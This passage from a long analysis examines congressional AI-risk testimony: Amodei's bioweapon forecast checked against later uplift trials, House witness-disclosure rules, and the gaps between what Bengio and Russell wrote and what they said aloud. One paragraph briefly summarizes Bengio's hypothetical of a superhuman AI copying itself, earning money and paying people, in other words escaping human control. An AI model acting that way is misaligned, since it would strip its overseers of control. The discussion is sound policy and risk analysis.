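So the claim had real work behind it, but the senators saw very little of it. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) gave the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered any interested senator a private briefing. Blumenthal may have learned more than the others, since at the hearing he mentioned a conversation with Amodei about the tests and contrasted Anthropic's experts with another company that he thought had used graduate students. Neither the written statement nor the spoken summary included the number of steps tested, a success rate or the name of an expert.

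Some of this secrecy was reasonable, because a list of the steps AI can help with might be useful to an attacker. But a success rate that did not identify the steps would have helped an attacker very little, and the senators would have learned whether "some" meant two steps out of 50 or 40.

Amodei called the extrapolation "straightforward", and his written statement included some arithmetic. He estimated the power of an AI system by multiplying together the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He said the number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year.

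Multiplying these figures gives growth of about 5.7 to 20 times a year. That would mean a 32-fold increase after two years at the slow rate, or an 8,000-fold increase after three years at the fast rate. This range covers only what goes into training. To predict when AI would fill in every missing step, the senators also needed to know how many steps models of different sizes had filled in so far. Anthropic's post the next day mentioned "indications" that larger models were more capable, but gave no figures. Someone had evidently looked at a trend, so the sentence had some basis, but the committee could not check it.

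Amodei's phrase "substantial risk" could mean a probability of 10 percent or 60 percent. His written testimony also said the danger would arise "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", a condition he left out when he spoke. AI companies did add guardrails, so the absence of an attack does not show that he was wrong.

Amodei's recommendations would have been false statements only if he did not favour them or had misstated a fact to support them. To check whether he favoured them, a committee could have compared them with Anthropic's lobbying on actual bills.

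Amodei said in an aside that Anthropic had briefed a number of US officials, "all of whom found the results disquieting". This was perhaps the easiest sentence in the warning to prove false, because a single official who was not troubled by the briefing would have made it untrue, and committee staff could have checked by phone. To convict him of perjury, a prosecutor would still have had to show that he knew of that official's reaction.

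Other researchers soon supplied the comparison that the hearing lacked. RAND (2024) had teams role-play planning a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some also with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Experts scored the plans, and RAND found no statistically significant difference between the two groups using the models of summer 2023. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* compared GPT-4 with existing resources and also found gains too small to be statistically significant. Both results are compatible with the models giving incomplete and unreliable help, but they could not show how fast that help was improving, which was the point in dispute.

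The subcommittee could also have looked for a witness from outside the AI companies. In December 2023, Rocco Casagrande told a Senate AI forum that his biosecurity firm, Gryphon Scientific, had worked with AI developers on these risks since February (*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD*, 2023). Its work included controlled experiments.

### The forecast in late 2026

Amodei's window of two to three years ran from July 2025 to July 2026. Shortly before it opened, AI companies began to treat the danger as a real possibility. According to Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*, novices who used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a small study did somewhat better on weapons-related tasks than those without it, though even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, saying it could no longer rule out that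 the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

That July, OpenAI similarly classified its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, while saying it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated that model as having reached its threshold for help with existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

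These classifications give some support to the words "substantial risk". They do not establish that AI can fill every missing piece, because a company can take precautions without being sure that a model is dangerous. Anthropic was also judging a danger that its own chief executive had predicted. OpenAI's decision is a useful second opinion from a competitor, although both companies gain some prestige from having powerful models.

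The best public test of novices took place just as the window opened. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 had only the internet, and the other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. From June to August 2025, they worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

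The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, so the trial came reasonably close to the unguarded conditions described in Amodei's written statement. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). A difference that small could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 percent succeeding against 55.3 percent, though this narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures and was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range ran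 from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced success, to 2.62.

Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. That makes sense for physical skills, such as judging whether cells look healthy, which are easier to learn by watching someone.

The trial is good evidence against a large jump in what novices could do with mid-2025 models, but weaker evidence against a moderate one. So few people finished that the researchers had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, and warned against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case. Trained scientists might benefit more from the same models, and the trial cannot show what models released a year later could do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, helped fund the trial, but the funders had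 no authority over its design.

The trial also shows that a supported forecast can be wrong. Before seeing the results, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish. They had a detailed question and relevant knowledge, but they overestimated both figures, the second by a factor of five. Their error did not make the forecast dishonest, and a witness with no evidence could have guessed the correct figure for the AI group, 5 percent.

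Amodei's extrapolation lacked adequate support when he made it, judging by what the senators received. If he meant that novices with AI would be able to carry out the whole process by the summer of 2025, the best available evidence suggests he was wrong. If he meant that there was a substantial risk of some wider group gaining the ability by mid-2026, the trial does not refute him, and the companies' precautions lend his claim some support. The second reading is closer to his actual words and much harder to disprove.

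### A reassuring forecast from the same witness

Near the end of the hearing, Amodei also offered some reassurance. He compared AI systems to cars and airplanes, and said the country needed people who could examine each machine for its benefits and dangers. "Once we measure that, I feel it's all going to work out well," he said.

This is a conditional personal probability, and it was false only if he did not feel that way. His warning moments later that "we're going to have a really bad time" without restraints does not prove he was insincere, because he was describing what would happen if the tests were not in place.

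Amodei's reassurance had less support than the biology warning. He cited no study or trend for it, and measuring a danger does not remove it. Earlier in the hearing he had said that testers would probably approve a dangerous system by mistake "at least once". He also set no date, and "work out well" could mean almost anything short of disaster. Nothing that happened by late 2026 could have proved him wrong, especially as the science of measuring these dangers was still incomplete. Hawley called the witnesses' answers "really helpful" and moved on to personal data.

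A reassuring forecast can be as testable as a warning. "No novice will be able to make a virus with AI's help before 2027" has a date, and it is clear what would prove it false. A witness who made that forecast would be easier to hold to account than one who predicted human extinction without giving a date.

### Does an oath discipline forecasts?

The case that an oath makes witnesses careful about facts but not about forecasts rests on four premises:

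1. An oath influences testimony mainly by making it a crime to say something the witness does not believe.
2. When a witness makes a forecast, only the witness's belief and the supporting facts can already be true or false.
3. Prosecutors can seldom prove that someone did not hold a belief.
4. The criminal law does not require a witness to have good grounds for a sincere belief.

The premise that an oath works only through the threat of prosecution is probably a little too strong. Swearing to tell the truth may make some people more careful even without that threat, though nothing in the AI hearings shows how large the effect is. The premise about what can be false is sound, but the oath still covers factual claims about how a forecast was made. An executive who called a forecast a "straightforward extrapolation" when nobody had done one would be lying about a fact.

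The premise most likely to weaken is that disbelief is hard to prove. AI companies write down forecasts, test results and risk assessments, so an executive who swore to a 25 percent chance of catastrophe after privately endorsing 1 percent, or the reverse, would struggle to defend the testimony. Still, tobacco prosecutors also had damaging documents and gave up on perjury. A witness who sincerely believes a claim does not commit perjury, even if the evidence for it is terrible. The argument therefore mostly succeeds.

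Witnesses may have reasons besides prosecution to be accurate, since reputation matters to scientists and executives, and Congress can call them back. On 29 January 1998, several tobacco executives reversed the industry's earlier answers and told a House committee that nicotine was addictive or that smoking caused disease, according to Nautilus' *The First Time Tobacco Executives Admitted Smoking Is Bad for You* (2026). But this took almost four years and a large leak of documents. The companies also wanted Congress to approve a legal settlement, and Senator Orrin Hatch was pressing for admissions as part of that process. The hearing corrected the industry's position but did not make the 1994 witnesses answer for their testimony. Steven Goldstone of RJR Nabisco, who gave one of the new answers, had not been among the seven executives who testified in 1994.

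Reputation is best at holding witnesses accountable for forecasts with a date and a clear outcome. Amodei deserves credit for giving dates, which made his warning far easier to examine in 2026 than a general statement of alarm. Reputation works worst for forecasts about extinction, because no one would be left to hold a witness accountable for wrongly ruling it out, and a witness who wrongly predicts it can keep moving the date.

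Members can make more of a forecast subject to the oath by asking about the present. They can ask which test results went into a trend, how many tests failed, and what would change the witness's mind. They can also ask whether anyone at the company has written down a much higher or lower estimate. The answer to that question is already true or false when the witness gives it.

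## What House witnesses must disclose about money and roles

Clause 2(g)(5) of House Rule XI requires nongovernmental witnesses to disclose some of their grants and company posts in writing. These facts are settled by the day of a hearing, so they are much easier to check than a forecast. People call the clause the truth-in-testimony rule, which is misleading because it covers a witness's background and money, not whether the testimony is true.

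### What the rule requires

The Congressional Research Service sets out the version for the 2025–2026 Congress. A nongovernmental witness's written statement must include:

- a curriculum vitae;
- any federal grant or contract, and any contract, grant or payment from a foreign government, that the witness or an entity the witness represents received in the past 36 months, if it relates to the subject of the hearing;
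- whether the witness is a fiduciary of any organisation with an interest in that subject.

Witnesses must give the amount and source of federal money, and the amount and country of origin of foreign money. The committee must post the disclosures online 24 hours before the witness appears, if practicable, and no later than the day after. It may black out details to protect the witness's privacy or security.

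A fiduciary is someone with a duty to act in another's interests. The rule's examples are a director, an officer, an advisor and a resident agent, so an academic who sits on an AI company's advisory board should answer yes. The rule requires only a yes or no answer. The standard House form also has room to name the organisations, but the House Energy and Commerce Committee's form has only boxes for yes and no.

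Witnesses decide for themselves which money "relates" to the hearing. They also have some control over which organisation's money they must disclose, because a witness who represents nobody else has to report only personal funding.

### How the rule grew

The House adopted the first version of the rule in January 1997. Witnesses had to list federal grants and contracts from the current fiscal year and the two before it. According to the official analysis, reprinted in *Truth-in-Testimony Rules*, the aim was to give members, the public and the press more context, including how far witnesses "have benefited from Federal grants and contracts". The analysis excluded Medicare, Social Security and farm price supports. The rule was aimed at people who received federal money to provide goods or services and then testified on related matters, not at companies hoping to avoid regulation.

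In 2011 the House required committees to post witnesses' disclosures online. In 2015 it added foreign funding to what witnesses must disclose, after press reports about think tanks. These included a 2007 exposé in *Harper's* and a 2014 *New York Times* report on large foreign government donations to prominent Washington institutes. Representative Jackie Speier, who proposed the change, acknowledged that the funding "may not distort the testimony" but said members needed to know about it to judge possible conflicts, according to *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight.

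The 2015 amendment also narrowed the rule by limiting disclosure to money related to the subject of the hearing, a limit that had previously appeared only in the 1997 analysis. POGO considered the wording weaker than Speier had intended.

In 2021 the House added fiduciary roles and foreign grants to the required disclosures and set the 24-hour target for publication. It also changed the reporting period from the current calendar year and the two before it to the previous 36 months. The old period ranged from about two years for a witness in early January to almost three for one in late December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* records these amendments. In January 2025 the House readopted the previous Congress's rules with specific changes, as the Congressional Research Service explains, and the disclosure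 requirement kept its 2021 terms.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export controls on AI chips, is one of two committees that ask for more than the House rule does. Its rules (Congressional Record, 2025) require witnesses to say whether they are negotiating for money from a foreign government or awaiting approval to receive it. Witnesses must also say whether they are active registrants under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, the law on people who represent foreign interests in the United States. But the committee's question about past money is narrower than the House's, because it covers only money related to both the subject and the witness's "representational capacity." The 1997 analysis includes that second condition, but the House rule does not.

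The House Committee on Natural Resources asks witnesses about any current or pending litigation that involves the federal government. Under its *Rules for the Committee on Natural Resources* (2025), a witness who fails to comply may lose the chance to speak, and the committee may leave their written testimony out of the record.

### What the rule leaves out

The money question covers only funding from the federal government and foreign governments. A witness does not have to list a grant from a private foundation, a salary from an AI company or a fee for private consulting, though someone who advises a company may have to disclose that role.

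The rule also doesn't require witnesses to disclose shares. A director of an AI company would answer yes to the fiduciary question whether they owned a tenth of the company or none of it. An engineer with several million dollars in stock might answer no, though that answer would be open to dispute because American law imposes some duties of loyalty on ordinary employees and the rule's list of examples is not exhaustive.

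These House requirements don't apply in the Senate, and POGO reported that the Senate had no similar rule. Neither Senate Rule XXVI nor the Judiciary Committee's filing rule requires witnesses to list their funders. An individual Senate committee could still ask for more disclosure in its rules or invitation letters.

Senators therefore depend on their own questions and on what witnesses choose to say. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Foreign Relations subcommittee in December 2025 that his employer was the fourth most valuable private company in the world (Chhabra (2025), in *Statement for the Record*). The first page of his statement also lists a fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a think tank. Those facts help a listener, but the company's value doesn't show what share of it, if any, he owns.

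Questioning can also produce an incomplete answer. In May 2023 Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money, and Altman replied under oath that he had no equity in OpenAI. OpenAI later explained on its website that he held no equity directly but had an indirect interest through a fund run by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to lead. The fund's investment was small, and Altman may not have thought of it. A form with a line for indirect holdings might have prompted him to mention it.

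### What AI witnesses have filed

The House publishes completed forms in its document repository. Two from the same week in June 2025 show how much their usefulness varies.

Linda Miller, co-founder of Tracklight, testified to the House Oversight Committee on 5 June about the federal government's use of AI. Her House disclosure form lists money from seven federal agencies, totalling about $3.4 million. The largest sum is $1,692,664 from the Department of Housing and Urban Development. She also named two other organisations, Program Integrity Alliance and Audient Group, apparently in answer to the question about fiduciary roles.

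The form disclosed that a witness testifying on federal AI had business ties to the agencies under discussion, so the rule worked here as the House intended in 1997. The entries do not show what the agencies paid for or how much each of the three organisations received.

Asad Ramzanali had testified a day earlier to an Energy and Commerce subcommittee about everyday uses of AI. On his form, *Witness Disclosure Requirement* (Ramzanali, 2025), he gave "self" as the entity he represented and "N/A" for government money. His written statement, *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (Ramzanali, 2025), introduces him as director of AI and technology policy at a Vanderbilt University centre.

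Ramzanali did nothing improper by testifying for himself. Many academics do, and he stated his affiliation openly. But a witness who represents only himself need not report his university's funding, so a member who saw "N/A" could not tell whether Vanderbilt had federal grants for AI research.

The committee's form also departs from the rule. It requires witnesses to report money received since 1 January 2020, more than five years before the hearing, although its instructions give the limit as 36 months. The date would have been right in January 2023, so staff may not have updated it. The error made the disclosure requirement stricter, but it also suggests that nobody was reading the form closely.

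### Four witnesses fill in the form

The table applies the rule to four invented witnesses at a House hearing on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The chief executive speaks for a company that has a $50 million Defense Department contract for AI, and owns 2 percent of the company. The professor speaks for herself and runs a $600,000 project on testing AI models, paid for by the National Science Foundation, a federal agency. The analyst speaks for an institute that gets 90 percent of its budget from one foundation worried about AI. The researcher has $400,000 from the British government for work on AI safety.

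| | Chief executive | Professor | Analyst | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal money | $50 million, Defense Department | $600,000, National Science Foundation, on a cautious reading | None | None |
| Foreign government money | None, unless a state fund's investment counts | None | None | $400,000, United Kingdom |
| Fiduciary role | Yes | No | No, unless also a director, officer or advisor of the institute | No |
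| Not on the form | The 2 percent stake | Any private consulting fees | The foundation | Any private funding |

The chief executive's form would draw attention to the defence contract, although his shares are probably worth far more to him. His curriculum vitae would at least make his job clear. Jack Clark's House statement from June 2025, for example, lists him at the top as Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy (Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*). Most listeners would guess that a co-founder owns shares, but not how many.

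The Qatar Investment Authority, which manages money for the Qatari state, invested in Anthropic in September 2025. The rule is less clear about such investments because it does not define "payment". The more natural reading is that money from a state-owned fund originates with a foreign government, which would mean that a witness who represents a company with such an investor should list the investment whenever the hearing is about the company's line of business. A company could argue, however, that buying shares is different from paying for work.

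The professor may not count as the recipient of her grant, because the National Science Foundation normally makes its awards to universities, which then pay for the professor's project. If she represents only herself, a literal reading of the rule would give her no grant to disclose. A careful witness would list it anyway, since she directs the work and may draw part of her salary from the grant.

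The analyst's form would be almost blank, even though his job depends on a single donor with a known view of the subject. The same would be true if the donor were an AI company and the analyst testified that fears of extinction were absurd. But the researcher would have to report a British grant that most members would find harmless.

### Compliance and enforcement

The best evidence on compliance predates the 2021 changes and concerns foreign policy more than AI. POGO examined the forms that nongovernmental witnesses filed with three House committees from 2016 to 2018.

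| Committee | Witnesses with no form | Answers about foreign money |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Affairs | About 10 percent had not filed | 77 percent filed and reported none related to the hearing |
| Armed Services | About 77 percent had no form online | |
| Appropriations | About 26 percent had not filed | Seven witnesses (4 percent) said yes; three of them gave the details |

The Armed Services figure overstates how many witnesses ignored the rule. The committee said it had received forms that it never posted, though the public could not read those either.

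Lytwynec, Sandoval and colleagues, writing for the Investigative Reporting Workshop in 2019, found that committees caused much of the problem. Between 2015 and 2018, at least 1,354 witnesses filled in forms that had no question about foreign money, nearly 17 percent of all the forms. Almost 700 more forms covered only money paid to the witness, not to the organisation the witness represented. Together, roughly a quarter of the forms left out questions the rule required. The Financial Services Committee alone collected 618 forms without the foreign money question, including some from a hearing on aircraft sales to Iran.

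When a form did include the question, witnesses could read "related to" narrowly. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, had received at least $1 million from the United Arab Emirates in 2017, but POGO found no related foreign funding on any of its experts' forms. In May 2019, Stephanie Segal and Philippe Le Corre testified at the same hearing on China's influence in Europe, and both recommended working with European governments. Segal disclosed her institute's European funding, but Le Corre ticked "no", although his employer, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also had European funding. Carnegie told Lytwynec and colleagues that the hearing was about China's influence and that Le Corre had taken no Chinese money.

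A witness at a hearing on "catastrophic risk from AI" could easily use the same reasoning to leave out a foreign grant for work on computer chips. CSIS, Segal's institute, sent a technology expert to testify in 2018 on China's pursuit of emerging technologies, and POGO found no form posted for him. CSIS told POGO that it took no Chinese money for policy research.

Le Corre also said that he had appeared in a personal capacity, although his form named Carnegie as the organisation he represented. A House Rules Committee spokesman told POGO that whether a witness appears in a personal capacity depends on the wording of the invitation. An expert invited as an individual does not have to disclose an employer's funding. The committee can still introduce that expert by job title, which lends the testimony the institution's prestige without revealing its donors. Witnesses from the Brookings Institution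 were more open. They said that their views were personal but usually answered "yes" anyway and linked to reports on Brookings' donors.

Some disclosure failures were not attempts to hide anything. After a hearing on Turkey, Naz Durakoglu of the Atlantic Council tried to correct her form by adding Turkish funding for a conference. Subcommittee staff told her the change was unnecessary and the form was already in the record.

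When Michael Cohen testified to the House Oversight Committee in February 2019, Representative Mark Meadows accused him of lying on his disclosure form by leaving out contracts with foreign companies, including the drug maker Novartis and BTA Bank in Kazakhstan. Cohen answered that these were not government companies. Representative Katie Hill then pointed out that the question covered only foreign governments, not all foreign entities.

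Hill was right about the text. Novartis is a private company, so a contract with it did not belong on the form. For a company with some state ownership, the answer would depend on how much control the state has and where the money came from, and the rule gives no test for either. Meadows and a colleague, Jim Jordan, asked the Justice Department to investigate Cohen's testimony, including the form, but prosecutors never charged him over it.

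The House has few ways to punish a bad disclosure apart from the criminal law on false statements. The 1997 analysis says that members cannot raise a point of order, a formal procedural objection, against a witness's testifying because a form is incomplete. They can object to putting the written statement in the record. POGO found no penalty in practice beyond possible criticism from a member on the House floor.

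In November 2021 a group of members tried to change this with H.Res. 805. A witness who "knowingly and willfully" failed to make a truthful disclosure would have lost the right to testify before the same committee for three years. The resolution had 46 cosponsors by early December but did not advance after its referral to the Rules Committee, according to Legilist's *Amending the Rules of the House of Representatives* (2021).

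The resolution would have required witnesses to report certain contracts with specified foreign persons and entities, which might have exposed a consultant's ties to a Chinese technology company. But it would also have replaced the general question about fiduciary roles with one about roles only at entities that had taken payments from specified foreign sources. A director of an American AI company that had taken no such payments could have answered no.

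### The argument over who pays AI witnesses

Most of the public argument about AI witnesses concerns money that falls outside the rule. Part of it is about companies that warn of danger. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are meant to control. The argument is that a large company can afford safety tests and paperwork that would put a smaller rival out of business. Sheehan (2026), a professor of public affairs writing for the conservative outlet Townhall, urged Congress to keep Anthropic's "hefty profits" in mind when the company asks for policies in its favour.

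Amodei replied to Sacks that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also noted that the California safety law the company had supported exempted smaller developers. The exemption is a fair answer about that law, but it does not settle whether other rules, such as licensing large models, would protect Anthropic from future competitors.

Companies that play down the danger also have an interest, and a more direct one, because they would save the cost of complying. In *Anthropic draws fire from White House with AI warnings*, Kirsten Martin, dean of Carnegie Mellon University's Heinz College, suggested another reason for the hostility. She said that when one large company accepts regulation, it "makes everyone in the industry look selfish".

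In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was paying for a programme that placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico later reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had testified to the House Science Committee in June 2023. The truth-in-testimony rule covered RAND's federal contracts, which provide most of its income, but not Open Philanthropy's grants.

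Critics say that this money shifts Washington's attention towards speculative disasters and away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. They also point out that Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so his philanthropy is not entirely separate from the company's interests. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs the fellowships, says its funders have no part in choosing or placing fellows.

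Defenders of the funding add that a foundation has no product to sell, and that it pays for research on AI risk because its donors already thought the risk was serious. RAND's 2024 study found that chatbots gave no significant help to people planning a biological attack, which is some evidence that RAND does not simply repeat its donors' fears. But one study cannot rule out that donors influence which questions an institute examines.

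The defenders are probably right that few of these experts say things they do not believe, but a funder can change what Congress hears without changing anyone's mind. If a foundation pays twenty people who already fear AI to work on policy full time, more of them will have the credentials and time to testify. A technology company that funds twenty sceptics has the same effect in the other direction. A disclosure rule that covered philanthropic and corporate money would reveal both kinds of funding.

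### Whether disclosure says anything about truth

Funding cannot make a claim true or false, so a member with access to the evidence behind a claim should look at that first.

Disclosure matters more when a member has to rely on the witness's judgement, because the value of that judgement depends on how likely the witness would have been to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose a member thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some AI danger is real, and believes that a witness would warn of it 90 percent of the time if it were real and 30 percent of the time if it were not. A warning from that witness is three times as likely if the danger is real, so hearing it should raise the member's estimate to about 43 percent.

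The estimate should rise to just 22 percent if the other numbers stay the same but the witness would have given the warning 80 percent of the time even without a real danger. This could happen if the witness's employer only hires people who think the danger is real. The same arithmetic applies to a witness who says the danger is imaginary and whose employer only hires sceptics.

A form can give a member a reason to revise that second number, but the number isn't on the form. It is hard even to tell which way an interest biases a witness. An AI executive with shares might exaggerate a danger to make the product seem powerful or to burden rivals, or deny it to avoid regulation. Clark told the House China committee that America could win the race to build powerful AI and that it had to "get safety right", and his company's interests could have influenced either claim. Shared funding is easier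 to interpret. If three witnesses agree and the same donor supports all of them, a member has fewer than three independent opinions.

Disclosure can also mislead. Segal and Le Corre gave similar advice about Europe, and both worked for institutes with European funding, but only Segal's form showed that funding. A member who trusted the forms would have been more suspicious of Segal, who had disclosed more.

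Members might not read the forms. After that hearing, Representative Tim Burchett told Lytwynec and colleagues that he had not seen the forms and that they probably would not have changed his view. "I think everybody up here has an agenda," he said. That suspicion is a reasonable defence against paid advocacy, but a member who distrusts all witnesses equally will give too little weight to those with no stake in the answer and too much to those with a large one.

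## Written statements, oral summaries and live questioning

A witness submits disclosures with a much longer written statement, which has room for evidence, sources and doubts. At the hearing, the witness summarises the statement in a few minutes, so anyone who only watches the hearing misses whatever the summary leaves out.

### Filing deadlines and time limits

The Senate requires written statements at least one day before a hearing. Committees usually set their own deadlines of 24 to 72 hours, according to the Congressional Research Service. They seldom limit the length of a statement, though some want a brief summary with it. Committee staff can write their own summaries before the hearing and sometimes give them to the press, so a reporter may first read a witness's warning about AI in a staff member's words.

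In the official print of the 25 July 2023 hearing, Yoshua Bengio's statement takes up 14 pages and Stuart Russell's takes up 21, with 44 notes. Someone who received both the afternoon before the hearing could read them and draft questions, but would have little time to check the technical claims against their sources.

Many Senate committees limit opening remarks, and each professor's summary takes up about a page and a half of print. Under House Rule XI, each member usually gets five minutes to question a witness, but a committee can set aside up to an hour, split equally between the parties, for longer questioning. Several Senate committees limit each senator to five minutes per witness until every senator present has had a turn. Some call on senators by seniority, alternating between the parties, and others by order of arrival.

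At the Senate Judiciary subcommittee's hearing on 16 May 2023, 13 senators questioned three witnesses in seven-minute rounds. A senator who wanted to hear from all three had just over two minutes for each, including the time spent asking questions.

A long answer can use up most of a senator's questioning time. Senator Chris Coons asked Sam Altman of OpenAI whether giving a model written principles would work better than training it on examples of harm. Altman began by explaining why OpenAI releases models at all, and Coons had to interrupt him with two and a half minutes left. Senator Lindsey Graham got a direct answer in less time. He gave Altman one minute on military uses and asked whether AI could let a drone choose its own target. Altman first said that nobody should allow it, then answered "Sure" when Graham asked whether it could be done.

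### What Bengio and Russell left on paper

In their written statements, both professors express likelihood in words, and neither gives a numerical probability of catastrophe. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) saw "a significant probability that superhuman AI is just a few years away". In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) thought that more data and computing power alone were "unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people in every relevant way. Bengio gave his "factor of 100" only in a spoken answer, and nothing in his written statement supports it.

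| Subject | On paper | Aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Russell on extinction | AGI could bring catastrophe "up to and including human extinction" | Machines might "take control"; no mention of extinction |
| Russell on the route to AGI | Several conceptual breakthroughs still needed | Language models are "a piece of the puzzle" and "progress is rapid" |
| Russell on investment | Eight organisations raised $20 billion in three months, with a source | "Roughly $10 billion a month", from "numbers I've seen" |
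| Bengio on expert disagreement | Geoffrey Hinton thinks the necessary ingredients are probably known; Bengio and Yann LeCun think some are missing | Not mentioned |
| Bengio on doubt | "A lot of uncertainty about the most extreme risks", with a link to arguments on both sides | Uncertainty about timing, when a senator overstated it |
| Bengio on regulation | It would reduce the danger; no figure | It might cut the probability "by maybe a factor of 100" |

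Some of the cuts made the testimony less alarming. No witness said "extinction" aloud during the hearing, though Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had read the statements, said it twice.

Russell's other omissions made his case sound firmer. In his written statement, he listed three breakthroughs that researchers still needed: a design that gives AI a consistent internal model of the world, a way to accumulate knowledge, and a way to plan over long periods. He wrote that it was "very difficult" to predict when they would come. A listener who heard about the rapid progress but not the missing breakthroughs could easily conclude that existing methods would soon produce AGI.

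Russell's spoken remarks to the senators also left out shorter hedges. In his written statement, language models are "probably" a piece of the puzzle, and the computing pioneer Alan Turing's 1951 warning begins "It seems probable". He dropped the first hedge when he spoke and the second when he paraphrased Turing. None of this was deceptive, and a speaker with a few minutes has to cut something, but these hedges were short enough to keep.

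Russell also left the explanation for his largest number out of his oral testimony. He told the senators that he estimated the cash value of AGI to be "at least $14 quadrillion". His written statement puts it at "about" $14 quadrillion, assuming that AI raises everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living, which would increase world output roughly tenfold. Converting a yearly gain into a present value requires a discount rate, which the statement does not give. An extra $700 trillion a year for ever is worth $14 quadrillion at a rate of 5 percent, but half that at 10 percent. Nine days later, in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a federal advisory group that he found the calculation plausible and traced it to Russell's 2019 book. The number matters to the argument about risk because Russell used it to explain why investors would keep pushing towards AGI.

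Bengio's most important omission was an assumption in his written argument that humans could lose control of AI, where he asks the reader to imagine an AI with superhuman skills, internet access and a bank account. He then asks whether it would be impossible for such a system to copy itself to other computers, earn money or pay people to do things for it, and concludes that nobody can give a strong guarantee that it would be. This is a reasonable argument for caution, since it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build the system. But it is a poor guide to how likely the disaster is, because many things that nobody can rule out never happen.

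His statement is unclear about that likelihood. He warns against waiting for a "Black swan" event, which he defines as one of low probability and high impact. He also says that without rapid new rules there are "significant chances" that AI's risks will far outweigh the opportunities for innovation. The two passages would be consistent if the second includes lesser harms, such as disinformation. No senator asked him which risks he thought improbable.

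The written statements also show where the witnesses' views overlap. Russell describes an experiment with MIT students in which chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, and Bengio links to the same paper. Someone who read both statements would count this as one piece of evidence. Someone who only listened to the testimony would not learn of the experiment. Bengio also thanks 20 people for feedback, including Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement in May 2023 calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. All three witnesses had signed that statement.

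In his written statement, Russell admitted that "we do not know how to write down a useful safety criterion" that would ban only the systems that threaten humanity's existence. Of the sentences that were not read aloud, this was probably the most useful to anyone drafting a law. He told the senators that AI systems should be taken off the market if they broke certain rules, but he left out his written description of such requirements as "necessary but not sufficient conditions for safety".

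### What the senators and the press took up

Blumenthal had plainly read Russell's statement, since he began his questions with a story from it. In a 1933 speech, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine". The next morning, according to Russell, Leo Szilard read about the speech and invented the nuclear chain reaction. Blumenthal did not repeat the passage on missing breakthroughs, which comes just before the story in the statement. Russell told the story to warn against relying on those breakthroughs to take a long time.

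Bengio pointed to his written testimony when he corrected Blumenthal's short timeline for superhuman AI. Russell, who answered next, talked about safety standards for nuclear reactors and did not mention his own written doubts about the timing. Nobody asked him during the two-and-a-quarter-hour hearing what scientists would still have to invent to build such AI. The other senators asked mainly about elections, scams, musicians' pay, Google's investment in Anthropic, chip factories in Taiwan and low-paid contractors in Kenya.

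Coverage of the hearing drew on both the oral and the written testimony. *Unchecked AI Could Create Bioweapons, Leaders Tell Congress* (Rossow, 2023), published the day after the hearing, led with the biological threat, which Dario Amodei of Anthropic had made the centre of his oral summary. *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, also quoted Amodei's spoken forecast, including the words "substantial risk", and Bengio's call for licences. *Unleashing the Power of AI* (Cuteanu, 2023) used Bengio's written statement and presented him as warning that mishandling AI could lead to catastrophe. Three articles cannot represent the whole press, but they suggest that a witness who wants a claim covered should say it aloud.

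### What questioning caught and missed on 16 May 2023

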